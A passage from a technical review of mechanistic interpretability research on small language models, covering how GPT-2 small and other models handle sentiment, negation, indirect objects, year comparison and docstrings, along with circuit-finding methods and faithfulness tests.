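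Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with longer context windows depend less on punctuation, or that Gemma differs because it was trained on a larger model's outputs. The first suggestion conflicts with their own figures. They rank Gemma's window as the longest, but their appendix gives 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. The suggestion also conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' expectation that longer contexts make summaries more important. Comparing three models that differ in size, architecture and training data can't show whether either explanation is right. A much better test would repeat the distance experiment in several models, use filler of hundreds of tokens, and report the effects of phrases and full stops separately.

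## Negation and the neurons that change sentiment

The movie reviews and mood stories contain no word like "not", so a head can copy a sentiment word's usual meaning and be right. In "You never fail", the usual meaning of "fail" gives the wrong answer. Tigges and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 small corrects the sentiment at the negated word. They tracked the projection onto the sentiment direction across layers for the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." At "fail" and "doubt", the projection starts negative and becomes positive after a few layers, while at "like" it goes from positive to negative.

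The correction can happen at the sentiment word only if the negation comes before it. In "Fail? Never!" the residual stream at "Fail" contains no information about "Never", so the model would have to make the correction at a later token.

The researchers then compared the projection at the negated word between the 1st and 10th layers in 27 similar examples:

| Method for finding the direction | Examples that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
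|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

The 96% for k-means and DAS is 26 of the 27 examples. The sizes in the last column are probably the new value's size relative to the starting value's, so a k-means projection of −1 would typically end up at about +0.69. They can't be the distance moved relative to the starting value, because a value has to move by more than 100% to cross zero.

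The published results include no control in which the same words appear without a negation. If "fail" also became positive in "You always fail", the flip would be poor evidence about negation. This could happen because the stream changes a lot between layers, and the researchers used the first layer's direction throughout for the plotted text. A general drift towards positive values can't explain the flip, since "like" moves the other way, but a reversal of the whole axis could. The experiment is also purely observational, as nobody patched the corrected value at "fail" to see whether later layers use it.

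### Why addition isn't enough

Suppose a head copies the same vector from a negation to whatever word follows. That vector would push "fail" and "like" in the same direction, but the two words need to move in opposite directions. Let $s$ be a word's usual sentiment (+1 or −1), and let $n$ be 1 after a negation and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $s$ and $n$ gives the right sentiment in all four cases, but two simplified neurons are enough to fix it:

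$$a_1 = \max(0,\; n - s - 1), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; n + s - 1), \qquad s_{\mathrm{new}} = s + 2a_1 - 2a_2$$

The first neuron is active only on a negated negative word. For "never fail", $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, so the sentiment goes from −1 to +1. The second neuron changes the sentiment of "don't like" from +1 to −1. Without a negation, both activations are zero and the word keeps its usual sentiment.

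In a transformer, a head could supply $n$ and the MLP could perform the remaining computation. A head could also perform the whole computation if its attention to "never" depended on the word it was attending from, so this argument doesn't prove that MLPs are responsible. Tigges and colleagues suspected in the 2023 version of their paper that MLPs were heavily involved, but they left the negation circuit to future work.

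### Neurons that write to the direction

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector $w_k$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation $a_k(x)$. Leaving out a constant, the MLP changes the projection on the sentiment direction $d$ by

$$d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\,(d \cdot w_k)$$

A neuron whose output vector is at right angles to $d$ has no direct effect on sentiment, however active it is. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. When Tigges and colleagues compared the neurons' output vectors with the sentiment direction, the similarities had extremely heavy tails, meaning that unusually many neurons lined up closely with it. They looked some of these up on Neuroscope, a website by Nanda that shows the texts on which each neuron is most active. In the labels, L3N1605 is neuron 1605 in layer 3:

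| Neuron | Active on |
|---|---|
| L3N1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| L5N671 | negative words after a contraction such as "didn't" |
| L6N828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| L6N1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

L3N1605 and L5N671 behave much like $a_1$ in the invented example. The two neurons in layer 6 seem to have a different function, since they respond where a text is about to change tone. These descriptions come from the strongest activations, and a neuron may respond to quite different things when it activates more weakly.

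### The "hesitate" neuron

To find out what activates L3N1605, the researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, so the method of direct logit attribution also works here, with the neuron's input weights $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ in place of the answer vector:

$$\Delta z = \sum_c w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot \left(h_c^{\mathrm{not}} - h_c^{\mathrm{always}}\right)$$

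Each term is one component's share of the difference between the two sentences at "hesitate". The largest shares came from heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and from the MLP in layer 2. In order of layers, the account runs as follows:

1. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the word before it if that word is "not", but not if it is "always".
2. The layer-2 MLP passes on a difference that comes from only a few of its neurons. One is L2N1154, which is active on words such as "don't", "not" and "no".
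3. Heads 3.10 and 3.11 add their own contributions, which the researchers don't describe. L3N1605 then becomes active and writes to the sentiment direction.

Step 2 is more complicated than it looks. In "I would not hesitate", L2N1154 is active on "not" but inactive on "hesitate". In "I would always hesitate", it is active on "hesitate". MLPs process each token separately, so its activity at "not" can reach "hesitate" only through a later head, perhaps 3.10 or 3.11. Alternatively, L2N1154 may inhibit L3N1605, and information from head 1.0 may remove the inhibition by turning L2N1154 off at "hesitate". The sign of the connection between the two neurons would help decide between these explanations.

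Tigges and colleagues fairly call their neurons "anecdotal examples". They report no experiment that disables L3N1605 and checks whether "hesitate" still becomes positive, or whether the model's next word changes. A neuron for "hesitate" also doesn't explain "fail" or "doubt". The examples make it plausible that MLP neurons help flip sentiment, but they don't establish a tested circuit.

### Patching whole layers

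Hatua ran patching experiments on all 12 layers of the same model to test the broader idea that early layers detect sentiment words and middle layers adjust them for context. A last-layer classifier with 95% accuracy on held-out data measured the effects. The dataset for sentiment words had 1,000 cases, although the test of word positions used 2,000 pairs. The other dataset had 8,000 pairs that differed in some element of context, such as "nice" and "not nice".

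| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping sentiment words has a measurable effect | Clear effects | Supported |
| Early layers have the strongest effects for words | Strongest in layers 0–3, with a peak in layer 0 | Supported |
| The effects are specific to the word's position | Average specificity score of 0.147 (p < 0.001) | Supported |
| The effects of words don't depend on context | Variability of 0.038 in layers 0–3 and 0.356 in layers 4–11 | Supported |
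| Context effects peak in layers 4–8 | No kind of context peaked in layers 4–7 | Rejected |
| Different kinds of context use different layers | 13 of 15 kinds had the same top three layers | Rejected |
| Processing is distributed | 15% of total importance in layers 0–3, 39% in 4–7, 46% in 8–11 | Rejected |

The contextual dataset also includes plain word swaps, such as "abysmal" for "incredible". These peaked in layer 11, while the word swaps in the first dataset peaked in layer 0. Both are the same kind of change to the text, so the difference probably comes from the patching. In the first dataset, the patches were at the sentiment word, which favours the early layers. If the contextual patches also covered the token that the classifier reads, they would favour layer 11. The two stages could therefore largely result from where the patches were placed.

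The rejection of the prediction about the middle layers also depends on where the middle ends. The prediction covered layers 4–8, but the totals count layer 8 as late. Importance rises steadily with depth, so layer 8 must account for between 9.75% and 11.5% of the total. Layers 4–8 therefore account for about half of all the importance and layers 9–11 for about 35%, though the last three layers still matter more per layer.

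Some of the other verdicts depend on inconsistent definitions. The methods section defines distributed processing as effects that concentrate in specific layers, while the results section defines it as effects that spread across layers. The figures fit the first definition better. The data description lists 14 kinds of context and the results list 15, probably because one kind is counted twice, among those that peak in layer 1 and again among those that peak in layer 11.

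Simple and intensified negation ("not nice", "wasn't quite outstanding") peaked in layer 11, while double negation peaked in layer 1. It's hard to see why the more complicated form would need fewer layers. The late peak for simple negation doesn't necessarily conflict with the early sign change at "fail", since the model could correct the word early and move the result to the last token much later. Hatua's paper is a single-author preprint. It patches whole layers, which can't separate heads from MLPs, so it can't test the account of the "hesitate" neuron.

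### Heads for negation in GPT-2 small

A search for individual heads came a few months later from Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and compared the probability of the same target word $t$ after each:

$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

The causal tests used 1,340 pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", 938 to rank the heads and 402 to test them. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. Neither is in the movie-review circuit or among the main contributors to the "hesitate" neuron. Setting the top heads' outputs to zero in the negated sentence raised the score, while doing the same to random heads had little effect.

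It is unclear what that rise means. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to understand negation. But a model that handles "not" correctly should give "Paris" a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which produces a positive score. Their template for capitals scored 2.04 on average, so the target was typically nearly eight times as likely without the negation, yet they record a failure rate of 100%. The scale seems to be reversed, unless they chose targets that fit the negated sentences.

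The researchers also replaced the zeroed outputs with those from the affirmative sentence. This should make the two sentences more alike and bring the score closer to zero, but the score, which averaged 0.96 for this template, rose further. The heads evidently affect the prediction, but these results don't establish that they carry negation. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 pairs, removing the heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755, and substituting the affirmative outputs raised it to 0.764. These changes are about 1% or less, and removal had the opposite effect on the ability sentences. The researchers also did not fully trace the MLPs.

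### Cancelling a word or building its opposite

The most thorough recent account is *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. It uses 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", to compare two possible mechanisms. A model could suppress words related to the negated concept, or it could build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" raises the score of "solid".

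In Llama, information about "not" reaches the negated word by layer 4, where a simple classifier can detect it almost perfectly. Head 1.0 may do something similar for "hesitate" in GPT-2 small. Attention around layer 14 then carries information about the whole phrase to the last token. When Zhou and colleagues blocked this transfer by letting the heads attend only to the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 raise the score of the right answer.

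Both construction and suppression occurred, but construction was more common. In over 80% of examples, the attention outputs promoted at least one word related to the negated phrase, and in over 30% they suppressed at least one word related to the original concept. An example counted if just one of ten words matched in any of nine layers, so 80% is a generous estimate, but the comparison between the two mechanisms is reasonably fair.

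The sign changes in GPT-2 small also fit construction better than suppression. Suppression alone would move the projection at "fail" towards zero, but in nearly all of the 27 examples the projection changed sign. The comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues looked for construction at the last token, not at the negated word.

They also found that a model can process negation and still answer wrongly. Llama got 95.2% of the affirmative prompts right but only 50.5% of the negated ones, with mistakes such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in 97.4% of pairs, adding negation moved the scores in the right direction. Some attention heads in later layers promoted the words' ordinary associations. Blocking attention from the most effective starting layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8% in Llama, and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral.

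GPT-2 small's movie-review circuit could have the same weakness. The heads that read sentiment directly are in layers 10 and 11, and the projection onto the sentiment direction at a negated adjective should have changed sign by then. On "I thought this movie was not good", a head that reads the sentiment direction would then favour a negative answer, while a head that copies the word "good" would still favour a positive one. This prompt could therefore distinguish the two kinds of head, which the original template can't do.

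## How small models carry out other narrow tasks

Researchers have traced circuits in small models for several other fill-in-the-blank tasks, involving names, years, function arguments and pronouns. None of these tasks depends on sentiment, so anything their circuits share with the movie-review and mood-story circuits probably reflects how transformers move information in general, or how researchers search for circuits.

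### Two names

The two-name task of Wang and colleagues uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small scores the right name, "Mary", above "John" 99.3% of the time. Researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple algorithm solves it: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit's 26 heads roughly follow this algorithm:

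1. At the word after the first "John", previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0, with 0.10 less precisely) attend back to the first "John". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, with 5.8 and 5.9 less clearly) use the record from step 1 to attend to the word after it. Both types write that the name has occurred before, and where.
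3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read this information from the second "John". The "S" stands for the subject, John. They change the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
4. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers. They attend to the right name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's losses when it is wrong.

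The last eight heads are backup name movers. When the researchers knocked out the three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads began doing the same job. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output but left the MLPs running, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The S-inhibition heads could tell later heads to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate these signals, the researchers patched the four heads with outputs from altered prompts. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's place. Let $t$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The results fit

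$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. It seems to encode a relative distance, since adding text before the sentence made almost no difference.

A similar pointer might direct the comma readers in Pythia-2.8b to John's comma rather than Anne's, which the mood-story experiments left unexplained.

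The algorithm also implies that the model should do worse when both names occur twice, because duplication no longer tells them apart. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

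### A later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Many answers are right, so they measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. With start year $Y$ and probability $p_y$ for each two-digit number $y$, the score is

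$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

The full model averaged 81.7%. For patching, the researchers changed the start year's last two digits to "01", which makes nearly every end year valid.

The circuit has seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads attend from the last token to "32" and raise the score of "32" itself, which is a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of larger numbers. The layer-11 MLP favours roughly the first fifty years after the start, apparently limiting the predicted length of the war. The layer-8 MLP affects the output mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct contribution to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its contribution through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

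When only the circuit's paths received the real start year and everything else received "01", the model scored 72.7%, about 89% of its normal score. With the inputs swapped, the score was −36.6%, which means the model favoured impossible years.

The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in the layer-10 MLP roughly compute greater-than. No single neuron does this, because each neuron's output vector raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, which its activation can only scale.

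It is less clear how the year reaches the MLPs. The residual streams entering them fell in order of start year when plotted in two dimensions, which suggests a simple numerical scale, but removing those dimensions hardly affected the task. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Removing a single sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b impaired its classification of film reviews far more. The two experiments measure different things, but neither is a reason to expect every narrow task to depend on one direction as heavily as sentiment does.

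The circuit also works on some related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance when the war "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on a price range. On a series of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added the layer-7 MLP and two more heads. When the prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorized facts and general arithmetic.

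### The next argument in a docstring

A docstring is a description at the start of a Python function, often with one line for each argument. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how a very small model continues this list of arguments. If the function's arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has described `load` and `size`, the next line should name `files`. The model got this right about 75% of the time.

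A model could get the answer by counting lines, or by eliminating the arguments that the docstring has already described. To rule out these shortcuts, the researchers added extra argument names to the definition. The model then chose the right word in 56% of cases, with an average logit difference of only 0.5 over the best wrong answer. The main steps are as follows:

1. In the function's definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 then copies this information from the comma to "files", which now holds a record of the argument before it.
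2. In the docstring, the last token so far is the "param" that opens the third line. Head 1.4 attends from there to the word after the previous "param", which is "size", and copies it. Head 0.2 probably provides the record that makes this possible.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend from the last "param" to the argument whose record matches "size", and copy that argument to the output.

In step 3, the two heads attend to all the arguments in the definition, but about twice as much to "files" as to the others. Heimersheim and Janiak believe they found most of the main mechanism, but their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

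The comma here stores information, as does the one after "John hates parties", but the model uses that information differently. The sentiment stored at the comma in the John example ends up in the answer, whereas "size" only helps the last heads find "files".

### Pronouns

After a phrase like "So Mary is a really good friend, isn't", GPT-2 small should continue with "she". Mathwin and colleagues (2023) looked for the circuit behind such completions and described their findings as preliminary, so this work is a weaker basis for comparison than the other three. The task resembles mood inference in that the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it and has to carry forward a property that the name implies.

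In the same model, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched for the components behind gender bias with three methods, including automated circuit discovery. Bias and grammar could well share components here, since a head that takes gender from "Mary" might also take a stereotyped gender from "nurse".

### What the circuits have in common

This table sets the three better-documented circuits beside the two for sentiment:

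| Task | Heads that act at the last token | Intermediate tokens | How the model gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 7.3 to 11.10 | the word after the first "John", the second "John" | copies a name |
| Later year | 5.1 to 9.1 | none reported | MLPs raise later years |
| Docstring | 1.4, 3.0, 3.6 | the comma after "size", then "files" | copies an argument |
| Movie review | 8.5 to 11.9 | the second "movie" | reads sentiment |
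| Mood story | 12.2 to 22.5 | a comma, the repeated name, "feels" | reads sentiment |

In every case, attention heads move information to the last token, usually in the second half of the model. This is the least informative similarity, because it follows from how transformers make predictions and from starting the search for the circuit at the output.

Not all of these tasks require the model to store information at intermediate tokens. In the year task, the seven heads read "32" directly at the last token. In the two-name and docstring tasks, the model has to combine pieces of information before it can use them, such as a name and the fact that it is repeated. The mood story likewise requires the model to connect an attitude to a person. The movie review has only one opinion and one film, so storing information at the second "movie" is less necessary than the intermediate storage in the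 other tasks. This fits the small effect that Tigges and colleagues measured there.

In all the circuits, several heads do the same job. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the backup heads may be due to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks with redundant parts. The sentiment heads could have backups too, which the search would probably have missed.

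Finally, one head can do different jobs at different tokens. Head 1.4 of the docstring model copies from a preceding token in the function's definition and works as an induction head in the docstring. This is a more striking example than the three double-role heads in the mood stories, because head 1.4 uses two different rules to decide where to attend, while those heads might be following a single rule.

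### Where the sentiment circuits differ

These circuits differ mainly in how earlier heads affect later ones. In the two-name task, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. In the docstring task, the stored argument name also changes where later heads attend. The summary writers in the sentiment circuits instead change what a later head copies, as far as anyone has tested. The prompts may partly explain this difference, since Wang and colleagues changed the names in theirs, while the flipped mood stories keep the names the same.

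Copying is also enough for two of the other tasks, because "Mary" and "files" are already in the text. It isn't enough for the mood story, where neither "excited" nor "nervous" appears, so some component has to turn an attitude to parties into a mood. In the year task, MLPs do the equivalent work, and anyone studying only the heads would have found seven heads promoting the wrong answer. Tigges and colleagues left MLPs out of both sentiment circuits, so they could have missed such a step.

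Neither sentiment circuit includes heads like the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score. The movie-review search kept heads whose patches reduced the logit difference, so it would have excluded any heads of this kind.

Wang et al. and Hanna et al. tested their circuits by running them with the other components ablated or corrupted, a test nobody has reported for the sentiment circuits. Their results of 87% and about 89% use different measures and different replacement values, so they don't show that one circuit is more complete than the other.

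### Heads that work on more than one task

Merullo and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether different tasks use the same heads by comparing the two-name task with one about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. Each prompt in the second task lists several objects with their colours, and the model must name the colour of one of them. The tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to pick one item from several in the text and copy it. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same, and the processes were largely the same too. This overlap suggests that researchers may not have to start again for every behaviour. Head numbers in GPT-2 medium don't correspond to those in GPT-2 small.

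The 78% overlap is strong evidence for reuse, but the researchers chose the tasks because they expected them to need similar processing, so the figure isn't an estimate of the overlap between two arbitrary tasks.

The year task is a less favourable comparison. Two of its seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the two-name circuit. Seven heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would include 1.3 of that circuit's 26 on average, so the size of the overlap is unremarkable. It is more telling that both are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the last token is "17", and "32" followed the earlier "17". An induction head would therefore attend to "32", the right number, without using any information about years.

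In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that two heads could produce most of the behaviour. Their findings extended to months and numbers, so these heads seem to help the model move one step along any familiar sequence.

Two of the nine movie-review heads, 10.1 and 11.9, are also among the eight backup name movers in the indirect object identification circuit. Both are direct sentiment readers. This overlap is again about what chance would produce, since nine random heads would include 1.6 of that circuit's 26 heads on average. None of the nine is in the year circuit.

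In the two-name task, head 10.1 behaves much like an ordinary name mover, attending to the right name and raising its score. Head 11.9 attends equally to both names and raises both their scores. Neither head is very important in that task, but both can evidently copy a word from earlier in the text to the output, which makes their behavior there relevant to the movie reviews.

That makes it more plausible that they sometimes copy the adjective in a movie review when it is also an answer word, instead of reading its sentiment. But copying is unlikely to be the circuit's main mechanism, because patching only the sentiment direction produced most of the full patch's effect.

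### Features and neurons instead of heads

A list of heads shows how information moves between tokens, but it says little about the information itself. Looking at single neurons is one way to get finer detail, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a transcoder, a separate network that predicts an MLP's output from its input $h$ by way of a much larger set of units called features:

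$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the predicted output, and $f$ keeps feature activations from going negative. Training also limits how many features can be active at once, in the hope that each will have one recognizable meaning. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

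*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on the year task, whose mechanism was already known. Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They traced which features affected the prediction for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year to see how the most influential features responded.

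The researchers found features that favour large numbers. This broadly agrees with the original circuit, but the details differ. The top feature for the answer "18" promotes years above about 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another feature is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. They also found features that track whether a number is odd or even.

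The features may be narrow because the researchers selected them on a single prompt. A feature for start years around 80 could not have appeared. If GPT-2 small has many such features, each covering a small range, its greater-than operation would look more like a lookup table than a general rule. The researchers say that similar features may exist for other ranges but give no count.

The top feature is also in layer 8, where Hanna and colleagues found that the MLP had little greater-than behaviour of its own. A cross-layer feature can write directly to the outputs of later layers, so this one may represent computation that the original model does in layers 9 to 11. If so, the transcoder is a good guide to which information matters but a less reliable guide to where the model processes it.

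Feature circuits can identify intermediate ideas that an attention head's number doesn't. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then intervened strongly, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value, and the most likely answer changed to "Sacramento".

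However, their method holds the attention patterns fixed when it measures how one feature affects another, so, as they note, it often misses features that matter because they influence attention. It would therefore be poorly suited to explaining how a head at "John" finds John's comma, which is the main open question about the mood stories.

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a separate dictionary of features may be unnecessary. They studied subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) had applied the methods of Wang and colleagues to a similar task in GPT-2 small, but Arora and colleagues used the much larger Llama 3.1 8B.

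Researchers ranked the MLP neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the model's choice of verb in 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to produce nearly the full effect, and ablating them removed almost all of it. The resulting circuits were about as small as those built from learned features.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation before that mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better estimate of each neuron's effect, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients.

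This method could be useful for following up on the "hesitate" neuron in GPT-2 small. Ranking all of the model's neurons by their effect on negated reviews, then keeping only the top ones, would test whether the model needs that neuron. But subject-verb agreement is a simple choice between singular and plural, so a circuit for negation might need many more neurons.

### Models trained to be sparse

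Ordinary training rewards correct predictions regardless of how many components a model uses. Several researchers have therefore changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which leaves far fewer routes to follow when tracing a circuit. But this approach requires training a new model, and findings about it may not apply to an existing one such as GPT-2 small.

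Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an existing model and train it further to attend to fewer tokens. They add a gate $g_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1, to every attention weight:

$$A^{\mathrm{sparse}}_{ij} = g_{ij}\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \Pr(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

Softmax alone can make a weight very small but never exactly zero, so some information always gets through. A closed gate blocks it completely. The training reduces the expected number of open gates as far as it can while keeping the prediction loss below a fixed limit. (The formulas again omit some rescaling.)

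For GPT-2, the loss limit was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and the trained model used only 0.22% of its possible attention connections. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its connections, with a loss of about 2.29 instead of 2.25, and its benchmark results were mostly similar to the original's.

Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits by ranking heads and keeping the smallest number that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On one task, copying the next letter of a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. The reduction in heads was smaller on the two-name, year and docstring tasks, where the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

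The 61 heads make up 42% of GPT-2's heads, though researchers usually explain this task with a few induction heads. The smallest possible circuit is probably smaller, because ranking heads one at a time handles heads that overlap or work together badly. But the result still suggests that nine heads may be too few to account for 90% of the movie-review behaviour in the same model, since that behaviour seems no simpler than copying a letter.

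The sparse model's smaller circuit may be the original with unnecessary parts removed, or the extra training may have replaced it with a simpler method that gives the same answers. To check, researchers could compare the nine heads with the most important of the original 61, and test whether both models make the same mistakes on unusual prompts. The same comparison on the movie reviews would show whether the sparse model still uses the route through the second "movie" when its attention is restricted. If it attends directly to the adjective instead, the summary was probably not a necessary step in GPT-2 small.

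A model trained on only one task can be simpler still. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a single layer with two heads and no MLPs can solve a symbolic version of the two-name task perfectly. The symbolic task is easier because it lacks the variety of real sentences. Even so, the gap between these 2 heads and the 26 in GPT-2 small's circuit suggests that much of that circuit's complexity comes from fitting the task into a model that also has to do many other tasks.

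## How well circuit claims hold up under testing

To judge whether 26 heads are too many for the two-name task, or nine too few for the movie reviews, we need to know what a circuit has to achieve. Wang and colleagues tested theirs for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the whole model, a complete one includes everything that matters, and a minimal one has no unnecessary parts.

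### The three criteria

Write $F(X)$ for the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ work normally and researchers ablate the rest. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. The simplest measure of faithfulness is $F(C)/F(M)$, which was 87% for the two-name circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, first subtract what remains after they ablate everything:

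$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If the model scores 3, the circuit 2.5 and the fully ablated model 1, the simple ratio is 2.5/3, or 83%, and the corrected ratio is (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 75%.

Completeness requires the circuit to respond to damage as the model does:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

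Suppose the two-name circuit left out the backup name movers. Removing the three main name movers would then ruin the circuit but barely affect the model, and the mismatch would reveal the gap. Nine heads have 512 subsets and 26 have about 67 million, so nobody can check them all in a large circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, note that researchers seldom use this test because it is complex and expensive. (Curt Tigges was also the first author of the sentiment work.)

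Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure minimality by removing one edge $e$ and averaging the change in the circuit's score $s$ over prompts:

$$\delta(e) = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\, s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x)) \,\right|$$

A $\delta$ close to zero doesn't show that an edge is unnecessary. Two edges that back each other up can both have a $\delta$ close to zero, even though removing both would break the circuit.

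The sentiment researchers report none of these three scores for either circuit, but they patched the movie-review circuit as a group, which flipped 97% of the answers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes tests that patch the circuit, which should change the answer, from tests that patch everything else, after which the answer should stay the same. The group patch is the first kind of test. Only the second kind forces the original review's sentiment to pass through the circuit alone. Neither kind has been run on the mood-story circuit.

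### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a head, later components sometimes change what they do and make up for part of the loss. This is self-repair, and it makes the ablated head look less important than it was. Let $c_A$ be what head A directly adds to the logit difference, and let $c_b$ and $c'_b$ be what a later component $b$ adds before and after the ablation. Then

$$\text{measured drop} = c_A - \sum_b \left(c'_b - c_b\right)$$

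Suppose head A adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 5, and ablating A raises head B's contribution from 0.3 to 1.7. The logit difference then falls by only 0.6, or 12%, although A was supplying 40% of it. Ablating B alone lowers it by 0.3. Ablating both lowers it by 2.3, far more than the two separate drops combined.

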